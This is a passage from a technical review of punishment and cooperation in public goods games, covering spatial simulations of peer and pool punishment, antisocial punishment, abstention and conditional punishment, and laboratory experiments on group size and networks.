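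This result requires plain cooperators and punishers to be separated. If a plain cooperator is among punishers on the same straight border, the neighbouring punishers deter defectors for it too, and it earns 0.7 more than a punisher in an equivalent position. Second-order free riding on a shared front therefore works just as it does in a well-mixed population.

### Which strategies survive

Helbing and colleagues mapped the outcomes at r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4. Their fine is the total a defector loses when all four other group members punish, and their cost is the total a punisher pays when all four others defect. These totals equal 4β and 4γ, respectively.

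| r | Cost and fine | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 3.5 | Fine too low for the cost | Defectors |
| 3.5 and 4.4 | Moderate cost and intermediate fine, such as 0.20 and 0.25 at r = 3.5 | Punishing cooperators and defectors |
| 3.5 | Very low cost and moderate fine, such as 0.005 and 0.12 | Punishing cooperators and punishing defectors |
| 4.4 | Low fine or high cost | Plain cooperators and defectors |
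| All three | High fine | Punishing cooperators |

For every cost of punishing, Helbing and colleagues found a fine at which cooperators who punish eliminated all other strategies. The required ratio of fine to cost fell as r rose. Cooperators who did not punish survived permanently only where r was high enough to sustain them without punishment and the punishers were too weak to affect the outcome.

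Defectors who punish bear the cost of punishing, and other punishers fine them. They never earn more than an ordinary defector with the same group-mates, but in a small region of low costs they survived by living beside punishing cooperators. They exploited these cooperators' contributions and helped them against ordinary defectors. A higher fine hurt the punishing defectors directly and a higher cost made punishing too costly for them, so either change ended this coexistence.

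### How large should the fine be?

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, studied the two kinds of punisher separately at r = 3.8, where plain cooperators can just survive without punishment. When the punishers were cooperators, a higher fine never reduced cooperation. At a full cost of 0.1, punishers abruptly replaced plain cooperators once the fine passed a threshold. As the fine rose further, the remaining defectors gradually declined, disappearing at a full fine of 0.326, or about 0.08 per punisher. Raising the fine beyond that made no difference.

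The warning in the title applies only to punishers who defect. These punishing defectors affected the outcome only when the full cost was below 0.095. They needed plain cooperators to exploit, the cooperators needed them to hold back ordinary defectors, and the two types spread together in a nearly constant ratio. But punishing defectors also fine one another, so a higher fine reduced their numbers until there were too few to protect the cooperators. At a full cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors reappeared once the full fine exceeded 2.17. Above 3.88, the punishing defectors died out and the population behaved as it would without punishment.

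Later simulations let punishers adjust their fines. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) included ordinary punishers and a second type who doubled both fine and cost in groups where at least half the members contributed. Players copied with less noise (K = 0.1). At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per defector, defectors dominated until the basic fine reached about 0.46, when the adjusting punishers abruptly took over. When these punishers instead doubled their fines in groups with few contributors, the basic fine needed to eliminate defectors was 10–20% higher.

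This fits the border calculation, since fines work best where contributors surround defectors. The saving is smaller than it looks because it refers to the basic fine, while the successful punishers charged twice that in every group with a majority of contributors. Lee and colleagues also found that at r = 2.5 defectors took over when punishing a defector cost more than about 0.7. Helbing and colleagues had found a fine that worked at every cost, so this limit may depend on the range of fines tested.

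In the simulations in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), the mildest punishers outcompeted harsher ones when conditions were favourable enough for cooperation to survive without punishment.

### An exact threshold under weak selection

All these results come from simulations in which payoffs strongly affect copying. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) calculated what happens when payoffs have only a slight effect. They extended pair approximation to games with any number of strategies, on large triangle-free networks where everyone has k neighbours. Under their main update rule, pairwise comparison, such a network does not help plain cooperators, so any difference from a well-mixed population must come from punishment.

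Defectors can no longer hold out against punishers, however few punishers there are at the start, when the fine exceeds

β* = [(k + 1)/3] × [c − rc/(k + 1) + kγ] − γ.

With c = 1 and groups of five, this simplifies to (5 − r + 17γ)/3. It follows from comparing a punisher with a neighbouring defector when punishers are rare. Because players copy their neighbours, the punisher has on average one punisher among their neighbours and another one step beyond that neighbour. The punisher shares two groups with the first and one with the second, so other punishers fill three of the 20 places for fellow members in the punisher's five groups. Defectors fill the remaining 17, and the punisher loses 17γ by punishing them and another 5 − r by contributing. The neighbouring defector shares two groups with the punisher and one with the punisher's punishing neighbour, and so loses 3β in fines. Both players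 receive the same amount from other people's contributions. The punisher therefore does better when 3β exceeds 5 − r + 17γ.

In a well-mixed population, a defector pays almost no fines while punishers are rare, so no fine is high enough. With r = 3 and a cost of 0.7, β* is 4.63. The next table leaves out plain cooperators and gives the share of defectors below which punishers win.

| Fine | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours |
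|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | Punishers always lose |
| 0.7 | 43% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 5 | 86% | Punishers always win |

A network therefore makes mild punishment less effective and strong punishment more effective. Above the threshold β*, the three-strategy game always ends with punishers and plain cooperators but no defectors. If players pay into a punishment fund instead of punishing individually, crossing a similar threshold leads to a cycle in which punishers displace defectors, plain cooperators displace punishers, and defectors displace plain cooperators.

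The equations also give the condition for punishers to gain on plain cooperators. A plain cooperator in the punisher's place would save 17γ, but its rival would escape three fines. As long as any defectors remain, punishers therefore gain if 3β exceeds 17γ, which means the fine must be at least 5.7 times the cost of imposing it. This ratio doesn't depend on r or on how common each strategy is. It rises steeply with the number of neighbours, from 3 with three neighbours per player to 23 with eight.

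Wang and colleagues found qualitative agreement with the earlier simulations, but at r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.025 per defector, β* is 0.54, more than six times the fine of 0.08 at which defectors disappeared in the simulations. The difference probably comes from how punishers cluster. When payoffs barely affect copying, a rare punisher has only a few other punishers nearby. Under strong selection, punishers form large clusters, where they heavily outnumber any defector who gets in.

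### What has to be local

In these models, space limits who shares a pot, whom players copy and whom they can punish. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, varied the three separately. They placed 100 players on a ring, each with four neighbours, and included the same four strategies as Helbing and colleagues. The multiplication factor was 2. A defector surrounded by punishers lost 6 units, and a punisher surrounded by defectors spent 3 punishing them. Players adopted another player's strategy only if it earned more, apart from random changes in 1% of cases.

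| Pots shared with | Players punish | Players copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Neighbours | Anyone | Most robust cooperation |
| Neighbours | Neighbours | Neighbours | Cooperation, with more defectors at times |
| Neighbours | Anyone | Neighbours | Cooperation, with 8% defectors on average |
| Anyone | Neighbours | Neighbours | Cooperation, with larger groups of defectors |
| Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Defectors take over within about 30 generations |

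When the game was local, cooperation survived whether or not punishment and copying were local too. When players shared pots with the whole population, cooperation needed both local punishment and local copying. The harm a defector does is then spread across the population, so its neighbours bear almost none of it, but a punisher next door can still make defecting unprofitable, and the defector's neighbours can see the lower payoff.

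Letting players copy anyone in the network helped cooperation when it was doing well and hurt it when it was doing badly. A defector in a local game lowers the income of the surrounding players, who then look for someone more successful to copy. If they can look further away, they copy prosperous contributors, or defectors if those are the ones prospering elsewhere.

Local punishment did not eliminate second-order free riders in this study. Cooperators who did not punish survived in stripes between the punishers, who kept defectors from spreading. Okada and colleagues caution that they tested a very limited kind of network, and their fines were large compared with a contribution of one unit.

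### Where plain cooperators still displace punishers

Spatial structure solves the second-order free-rider problem only while defectors are present and punishers face them separately from plain cooperators. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers still replaced plain cooperators in groups of up to 25 and on networks with randomly redirected links. But they expect the well-mixed outcome as groups approach the size of the population, with plain cooperators undermining the punishers and defectors then taking over. Under weak selection, plain cooperators gain on punishers even in groups of five if the fine is less than 5.7 times the cost of imposing it. According to Roberts, laboratory experiments commonly use a fine of three times the cost.

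Strong punishment creates another difficulty because it removes the defectors who put plain cooperators at a disadvantage. Punishers and plain cooperators then earn the same, so chance decides which type takes over. Helbing and colleagues ran some simulations for up to ten million rounds and concluded that punishers win, because they are in the majority by the time defectors disappear. But a majority does not guarantee success when payoffs are equal. On a regular network, a type with 80% of the players takes over in about 80% of cases. If plain cooperators take over, nobody is left to punish defectors who appear later.

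A small supply of new defectors prevents this. In the simulations, rare random changes of strategy kept producing defectors, who invaded areas of plain cooperators more easily than areas of punishers. This greatly sped up the punishers' victory. In a well-mixed population, where strategies do not form separate clusters, the same occasional defectors would gradually eliminate the punishers.

Punishers benefit throughout from the assumptions that nobody punishes contributors and that defectors never retaliate. A third assumption works against them, which is that a fined defector earns less but does not react to the fine. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes this effect, which only closes the payoff gap between defectors and punishers, from punishment that gets defectors to contribute.

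Punishing can be profitable even without a network if it turns defectors into contributors. In a group of five with r = 3, a defector who starts to contribute adds 0.6 per round to every other member's income. A player who spent 0.7 on punishing that defector is better off after two rounds, if the group stays together and the former defector keeps contributing. Roberts argues that, because of such returns, punishment in repeated games often poses no second-order dilemma.

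But other members receive the same 0.6 without punishing, so when one punisher is enough, the rest do better by leaving punishment to that player. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, and it leads to a mixture of punishers and cooperators who don't punish. Roberts calculates that about two thirds of players would punish if each unit spent on punishment took three from a defector and the net cost of a contribution to its giver equalled the benefit to each of the other members.

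## Pool punishment, punishment of cooperators and the option to abstain

Peer punishers pay only when they meet a defector, whereas pool punishers pay a fee into a fund before the game. The fund fines free riders, much as taxpayers finance a police force whether or not anyone commits a crime. The fee makes pool punishment more expensive, but it also reveals who refuses to pay for punishing. In well-mixed populations, both kinds of punisher usually get started only if players can stay out of the game.

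### A fee that never goes away

In the version that Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, simulated, a pool punisher contributes one unit to the pot and pays a fee γ. A defector loses a fine β if the group contains at least one pool punisher, however many there are. If n of the G members contribute, the payoffs are

plain cooperator: rn/G − 1

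pool punisher: rn/G − 1 − γ

defector: rn/G − β, or rn/G if the group has no pool punisher

Suppose that all five players in a group contribute and r = 3. A plain cooperator earns 2, and so does a peer punisher, who has nobody to fine. A pool punisher earns 1.8 because it still pays a fee of 0.2. Once defectors have gone, plain cooperators can replace peer punishers only by chance, but they replace pool punishers because they earn more. When the pool punishers are gone, nobody is left to deter new defectors.

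The fund can close this gap by fining plain cooperators too. Peer punishers find that difficult because, when everyone contributes, a plain cooperator looks exactly like a peer punisher. Pool punishers reveal themselves by paying the fee. The fee also pays for fining people who withhold it, so the fund doesn't need extra volunteers to do that.

### How abstaining lets punishers in

Rare punishers do badly among defectors under either system. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) showed that peer punishers can overcome this disadvantage if players may abstain for a small fixed income. The study modelled a well-mixed population of 100, with groups of five, r = 3, an abstainer's income of 1, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3 per defector punished. Players mostly copied higher earners and very rarely switched strategy at random, so the population seldom contained more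 than two strategies at once.

Defectors earn nothing in a population of their own kind, and abstainers, who earn 1, soon replace them. If two punishers then meet among the abstainers, they share the pot only with each other, have nobody to punish, and earn 2 each. A single punisher takes over a population of abstainers about 7% of the time, compared with 1% if payoffs had no effect.

| Game | Punishers | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
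|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Players may abstain, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Players may abstain, punishers fine defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Players may abstain, punishers fine defectors and abstainers | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The percentages are long-run shares of time. Punishers stop dominating when plain cooperators spread by chance and defectors follow, but abstention then gives punishers another opportunity to take over. Fining abstainers cuts the first punishers' chance of taking over from 7% to 0.5%, because they have to pay to fine nearly everyone they meet. Hauert and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out of some public goods, such as a stable climate.

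### Fining those who do not pay the fee

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, added pool punishers to a similar model. Contributors received no share of their own contribution, which makes the dilemma slightly harsher. The fee was 0.7, and each pool punisher in a group added 0.7 to every free rider's fine. For players who always copy higher earners and hardly ever switch at random, their formulas give the following shares of time in a population of 100:

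| Punishers available | Do they fine plain cooperators? | Pool punishers | Peer punishers | All other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | 14% | – | 86% |
| Pool only | Yes | 100% | – | 0% |
| Peer only | Either way | – | 94% | 6% |
| Both | No | 0.3% | 95% | 5% |
| Both | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without fines for plain cooperators, the strategies replace each other in a cycle. Pool punishers replace abstainers, plain cooperators replace pool punishers, defectors replace plain cooperators, and abstainers replace defectors. Fining plain cooperators breaks the cycle by preventing them from replacing pool punishers. A plain cooperator in a group with four pool punishers saves the fee of 0.7 but pays a fine of 2.8. A peer punisher in the same group pays the same fine because it doesn't pay the fee either.

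The same rule does not help peer punishers. They can tell that a cooperator is not a punisher only when there is a defector it fails to punish, and the three types almost never coexist in this model.

Each player earns 1.3 when everyone is a pool punisher, compared with 2 when everyone is a peer punisher and 1 for abstaining. Copying higher earners still leads the population to pool punishment, because it is harder to invade than peer punishment. If the fee for pool punishment rose above 1, abstainers would earn more than players in a population made up entirely of pool punishers.

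All these results require the option to abstain. When everyone had to play, defectors took over even if pool punishers fined cooperators who did not punish, because the first few punishers could never do well. Other ways of running a fund may avoid this requirement. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) adds a second game over a shared punishment pool after the public goods game, and reports that punishment evolves there without any other mechanism known to favour cooperation.

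### Pool punishers on a lattice

On a square lattice, pool punishers can survive without abstention and without fining plain cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues used the familiar five groups of five, with pairwise comparison and noise K = 0.5. At a straight border between pool punishers and defectors, the border punisher pays five fees. The defector opposite pays four fines, because four of the defector's five groups contain a punisher. The punisher earns more if

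2.2r − 5 − 5γ + 4β > 0.

At r = 2, the fine must exceed 0.15 + 1.25γ. In simulations with little noise, the fine at which punishers replaced defectors rose by about 1.25 for each unit added to the fee, which matches the formula's slope.

A higher fine does not simply mean fewer defectors, however. With a low fee, the survivors changed as follows when the fine rose:

| r | Fee | Lowest fines | Higher fines | Highest fines |
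|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.01 | Defectors | Defectors and pool punishers, then pool punishers alone | All three types |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | Defectors | Defectors and pool punishers | All three types |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | Defectors and plain cooperators | Defectors and pool punishers | All three types |

In the last column, the types replace one another across the lattice in the same cycle that Wang and colleagues found under weak selection. Plain cooperators gain on pool punishers because they don't pay the fee, and only defectors keep plain cooperators in check. A heavier fine weakens defectors and so indirectly harms the punishers who impose it. Within this cycle at r = 2, the punishers' share fell as the fine rose but increased as the fee rose. Under peer punishment, by contrast, a high enough fine always eliminated defectors.

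At r = 3.5, with a fee of 0.4 and a fine just below 1.30, the cycle could also end because the swings between the three types grew until one type died out. If plain cooperators disappeared first, pool punishers took over the lattice. If pool punishers disappeared first, defectors took over. At r = 3.8, where plain cooperators can survive on their own, too high a fee eliminated the pool punishers.

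Small simulations can miss the cycle. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a random start on a lattice with 390 players on a side ended with only pool punishers. When Szolnoki and colleagues instead started with large blocks of each type, the cycle developed and then invaded an area of pool punishers. A random start led to the cycle only on lattices with more than 1,500 players on a side.

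According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, peer punishers prevail over pool punishers under most conditions, and pool punishers survive only if peer punishment is weak. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) examines such a case, in which a peer punisher spends as much as a pool punisher only when all four other group members defect. If the fee was low, pool punishers could displace both peer punishers and cooperators who don't punish.

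### Can the fund pay for its fines?

None of these models checks whether the fees cover the cost of punishing. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, kept accounts for the whole lattice. Each pool punisher pays a total fee γ, each defector pays a total fine β, and each plain cooperator pays a fraction δ of that fine, wherever they are. Punishing costs the fund as much as it costs the offender, so its balance per player is

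γ × (share of punishers) − β × (share of defectors + δ × share of plain cooperators).

Plain cooperators and punishers differ only in what they pay, so punishers win if δβ is greater than γ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the fine β must exceed 2. In simulations at r = 4, plain cooperators eliminated punishers at a fine of 1.99, and punishers eliminated plain cooperators at 2.01.

When only punishers and defectors remain, the fund breaks even as long as defectors make up no more than γ/(γ + β) of the population. For a fee of 1, that is half the population at a fine of 1 and a third at a fine of 2. Perc contrasts this with the finding that even a few plain cooperators ruin the fund, and concludes that second-order free riders are a greater danger than defectors. But this contrast follows largely from the assumption that fees and fines are uniform. Under that assumption, either punishers or plain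 cooperators earn more than the other everywhere, so the two cannot coexist, and if plain cooperators survive, no punishers are left to pay into the fund.

The model also keeps fining free riders after the fund is empty. With δ = 0.5 and a fine below 2, no punishers survive, yet defectors still pay twice as large a fine as plain cooperators, which helps cooperation at lower values of r. Perc suggests that loans or lobbying could keep an underfunded institution going, but the model includes neither. His calculation therefore identifies when a fund could cover its costs, but not what happens when it can't.

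### When free riders punish contributors

In the models discussed so far, only contributors could punish. Antisocial punishment, which targets contributors, could undo their advantage. In 2010, David Rand and colleagues reported that it could stop cooperators from invading defectors on a lattice. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) added antisocial punishment to the models with abstention. Players could contribute, defect or abstain, and could separately decide whether to punish each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. With these strategies available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions.

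García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, traced the disagreement to the abstainers. They compared three sets of strategies, using groups of five, r = 3 and a fine of 1:

| Who can punish whom | Strategies | Does punishment support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Only contributors punish, and only defectors | 4 | Yes |
| All participants can punish one another, but abstainers are not involved | 9 | Yes |
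| Everyone can punish everyone, including abstainers | 24 | No |

Under strong selection, the sets of four and nine strategies led to the same amount of cooperation. Antisocial punishment by defectors matters little, probably because contributors don't have to invade defectors directly. Abstainers replace the defectors first, and contributors then replace the abstainers. If abstainers can punish, though, they can block this second step. Two contributors who meet three such abstainers earn 2 each from the pot and then lose 3 in fines.

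Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what abstaining means. In García and Traulsen's example of a group hunt, somebody who stays away can't see who helped, and so has no basis for punishing. In a village where people who stay out of a project still watch and resent it, the larger set of strategies would be more appropriate. The original model can't be defended just by saying that antisocial punishment seems pointless, because a model that excludes such punishment in advance can't explain why it should be rare.

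### Free riders who undermine antisocial punishers

Antisocial punishers also have a free-rider problem. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) simulated a compulsory game on a square lattice with plain cooperators, ordinary defectors, contributors who punish all defectors, and defectors who punish all contributors. Both kinds of punisher imposed the same fine and bore the same cost, each stated as the total when all four other group members are involved.

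At r = 3.8, antisocial punishment had little effect. When the cost of punishing was 0.4, contributors who punished replaced those who did not once the fine exceeded 0.229, and they eliminated the defectors at a fine of 0.361. Antisocial punishers survived only in a small region where the cost was very low.

At r = 3, plain cooperators cannot survive unaided. When Szolnoki and Perc left only the two kinds of punisher on the lattice, the contributors died out at every level of fine and cost. The border calculation suggests that this happens because the two opponents, both at a straight border and at a step, have equal numbers of enemies in their groups and so incur the same fines and punishment costs. These cancel out, leaving the contributor no better off against the defector than without punishment.

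Adding ordinary defectors reversed the result over a sizeable range of fines and costs. Near contributors, an ordinary defector gets the same share of the pot as an antisocial punisher but doesn't pay to punish anyone. Ordinary defectors therefore spread into areas of antisocial punishers, while punishing contributors spread into the areas of ordinary defectors behind them. A thin moving layer of ordinary defectors separates the two kinds of punisher until the antisocial punishers die out, and the contributors then eliminate the remaining defectors.

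Szolnoki and Perc tested this directly with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. A large block of punishing contributors shrank when it bordered on antisocial punishers, whereas a small block surrounded by a layer of ordinary defectors grew to fill the lattice. Lowering the cost of punishment removed much of the ordinary defectors' advantage. With a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, the three types coexisted in a cycle, and at still lower costs antisocial punishers could take over.

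The escape depends on a large population. From a random start, both contributing types collapse before clusters can form, and punishing contributors recover only if a few happen to survive among ordinary defectors. On a lattice of 640,000 players, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, a few barely survived. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the 2010 study's sensitivity to starting conditions to its smaller population and treat it as a distortion. That is reasonable for a theory of large populations, but in a community of a few hundred people the early collapse would usually be permanent. In a well-mixed population, defectors win at r = 3 in any case.

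### Punishing only when others do

A punisher can also limit the cost by waiting for company. In Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, unconditional punishers fine every defector in full. Conditional punishers reduce both fine and cost in proportion to the number of punishers in the group, counting themselves. In a group of five where everyone else defects, with β and γ again standing for the full amounts, the two kinds compare as follows:

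| Punishers in the group | Cost to each, unconditional | Cost to each, conditional | Fines per defector, unconditional | Fines per defector, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00γ | 0.25γ | 0.25β | 0.06β |
| 2 | 0.75γ | 0.38γ | 0.50β | 0.25β |
| 3 | 0.50γ | 0.38γ | 0.75β | 0.56β |
| 4 | 0.25γ | 0.25γ | 1.00β | 1.00β |

A conditional punisher saves the most, compared with an unconditional one, when it is the only punisher in its group, which is also when punishing achieves least. When four punishers face a single defector, both types punish equally severely. At a straight border on the lattice, punishing conditionally lowers the punisher's cost from 1.75γ to γ and the defector's fines from 1.75β to 1.19β. The saving outweighs the weaker fines if γ is more than three quarters of β.

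The simulations show the same trade-off. At r = 3.8 and a full cost of 0.3, plain cooperators and defectors shared the lattice when fines were low. As the fine rose, conditional punishers replaced the plain cooperators. At still higher fines, unconditional punishers replaced the conditional ones and finally eliminated the defectors. Conditional punishers displaced plain cooperators at a lower fine than unconditional punishers needed in the earlier model, which had no conditional punishers. When the full cost exceeded about 0.56, unconditional punishers could not coexist with defectors at any fine.

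At r = 3.5, only defectors survived on the lattice unless the fine was high enough to sustain punishers. Above that threshold, unconditional punishers did better if the cost of punishing was fairly low, and conditional punishers did better if it was high. When fines were high enough to eliminate all other strategies, the two kinds of punishers earned the same, and which one prevailed was random.

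These simulations let only contributors coordinate their punishment. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every strategy, including coordinated punishment of contributors. Coordinated punishment of free riders could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited how long it lasted.

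## What people contribute on fixed and changing networks

Most of the models above assume that players copy others who earn more. In experiments, people seem to respond more to what those around them contribute, and a fixed network then usually makes little difference to how much they give. One experiment with a two-player game is an exception. Letting people choose their partners has raised cooperation in several experiments, even when returns were too low for a fixed network to help.

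### How contributions start and decline

In a typical experiment without punishment, the same few people play together for ten rounds. They receive new money each round and then learn how much the group gave. People in small groups usually contribute 30–50% of their money at first and less as the game goes on (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019, *Public good provision by large groups*). The early contributions cannot just be an investment in later rounds, because people also cooperate a fair amount in games they play only once (Van Lange and Bergmann, *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*).

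Many researchers explain the decline by conditional cooperation, the tendency to contribute more when others do. In 2010, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter proposed that conditional cooperators cut back when they find that others give less than they do. Contributions can therefore fall even if nobody becomes more selfish. If everyone gives 87% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions that start at 42% of the endowment fall to 12% by the tenth round, which is close to what Weimann and colleagues observed in groups of eight.

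Average contributions can decline smoothly even when groups differ widely. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in which some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into lasting free riding.

### Groups of up to a thousand people

Olson expected large groups to fail because one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested this in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, using 87 games with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In most games, students earned extra course credit and rounds lasted several days. Students who missed a round were counted as contributing nothing. Groups of 40 and 100 still provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the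 Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this held at a marginal return of 0.3, but group size had no significant effect at 0.75.

At a marginal return of 0.3, a dollar contributed produces $1.20 for a group of four but $30 for a group of a hundred. Isaac and colleagues also tried a marginal return of 0.03 in groups of 40, where a dollar produces $1.20. Contributions then started lower and fell much faster. In the one group that played this version for cash in a single session, they reached zero by the last round. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had similarly found that groups of 10 contributed less than groups of 4 when the marginal return fell with group size, but not because of size alone.

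Weimann and colleagues connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play for cash at the same time. Altogether 5,160 people took part, with eight groups in each condition. Contributions in five of the conditions, as a share of the endowment, were:

| Group size | Marginal return | r | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
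| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good much as small ones do, contrary to Olson. Groups of 100 with a marginal return of 0.04 did not contribute significantly less than groups of eight with a marginal return of 0.25. But r was twice as high in the larger groups, and when it was 2 in both, the groups of 100 contributed half as much. Contributions in all the large groups had nearly disappeared by the tenth round. These results contradict Olson if he meant that large groups provide nothing, but they support his weaker claim that groups provide less as they grow, at least when r stays constant.

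Doubling the marginal return from 0.02 to 0.04 raised contributions by 70–80%, although it reduced a contributor's loss on each euro only from 98 to 96 cents. This suggests that people care about what the group gains. Weimann and colleagues propose that cooperation depends on how obvious the mutual benefit is. They measure this by subtracting 1/G from the marginal return, which gives the group's net gain from one contributed unit (r − 1) divided by the number of members (G).

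The largest experiment, in Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared one group of 100 people with one of 1,000. Participants made one decision a day for two weeks, and r was 10 in both groups, so the marginal return was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one. Contributions started at close to half the endowment, rose slightly for a few days and then declined slowly, with no visible difference between the groups. This similarity is hard to reconcile with Weimann and colleagues' German results, because their measure of mutual benefit is ten times lower in the larger group. But with only one group of each size, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

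Pereda and colleagues found that information about other people's contributions had a clearer effect. In four more groups of about 100, participants learned how many people had chosen each level of contribution. Those who saw these numbers without the average tended to give either everything or nothing. Only about 37% of participants showed a statistically significant tendency to follow the group's average contribution, and around half showed no significant connection to either the average or the most common choices. Conditional cooperation therefore describes groups better than it describes many of their members.

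Other studies of group size also disagree. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the marginal return was low, but less when it was high. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, studied a good whose benefit rises quickly with the first contributions and then levels off, and found that groups of intermediate size cooperated most. A meta-analysis across 18 countries found no significant effect of group size, according to *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment*. These studies differ in how the return changes with group size, so they do not all measure the same effect.

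### Contributions on five different networks

Even when everyone shares one pot, a network can affect how much people contribute if it determines whose contributions each person sees. In 2010, Enrique Fatas and colleagues reported that contributions differed significantly between networks of this kind. They attributed the differences to conditional cooperators, who could respond only to the contributions they knew about.

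In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010), the network also determined who benefited from each contribution. Each game had 24 players with five neighbours each, and lasted ten rounds. Players could contribute up to ten points per round, and each point contributed gave 0.4 points to the contributor and to every neighbour. The most clustered network consisted of four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were neighbours of one another, and the least clustered was a random network with a clustering coefficient of 0.09. In 23 games on five networks, contributions declined similarly on all of them and did not differ significantly between them in any round. Each network had only three to eight games, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

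Conditional cooperation can explain why the network made no difference. Suppose again that everyone gives 87% of their neighbours' average contribution. If all players have five neighbours, each contribution counts in five of these averages, so the network-wide average falls by 13% per round however the links are arranged. On a network with hubs, the hubs' contributions would count in more averages, but this could lower contributions as easily as raise them.

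Suri and Watts tested whether people responded to their neighbours by running 30 games in which, unknown to participants, a computer played four of the positions. The computer contributed either everything or nothing in every round, and almost every participant had exactly one computer-played neighbour. On all five networks, participants gave more next to full contributors and less next to free riders. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more similar, whether high or low, so clustering did not raise contributions overall.

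In 20 further games, the computer played two adjacent pairs of full contributors. Participants two steps away from them gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when all the players were human. Participants next to two full contributors gave more than those next to none, but less than those next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that so much generosity tempted people to free ride.

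These results conflict with a claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis, also from 2010, that cooperation spreads to people three steps away. Their data came from an experiment that reshuffled the groups after every round, so they could not observe cooperation spreading through a fixed network. The effect would also fade quickly if people responded to their neighbours' average. A player who gives five points more raises the average each neighbour responds to by one point. A neighbour who matches 87% of this increase gives 0.87 points more, and the next player gives only about 0.15 points more.

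Alessandra Cassar had reported in 2007 that groups of 18 people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. Suri and Watts point out that the difference was about as large in the first 20 rounds as over all 80. Groups that start with more cooperation tend to keep it, so the difference could have arisen by chance at the beginning.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

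Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had high-school students play on a square lattice and on a network with hubs. They concluded that population structure does little to promote or hinder cooperation. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, concluded the opposite, at least for games in which the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k.

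Rand and colleagues placed people on a ring with k neighbours each, half on either side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation did not decline significantly when players kept their positions, but it did when the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

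The second experiment placed 1,163 online participants on rings of about 24 people. It tested each of the three benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) with two, four and six neighbours per person (k). In the second half of the 15 rounds, cooperation held steady if b/c was above k and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators formed lasting clusters only when b/c was above k, and even then reshuffling the players made cooperation decline.

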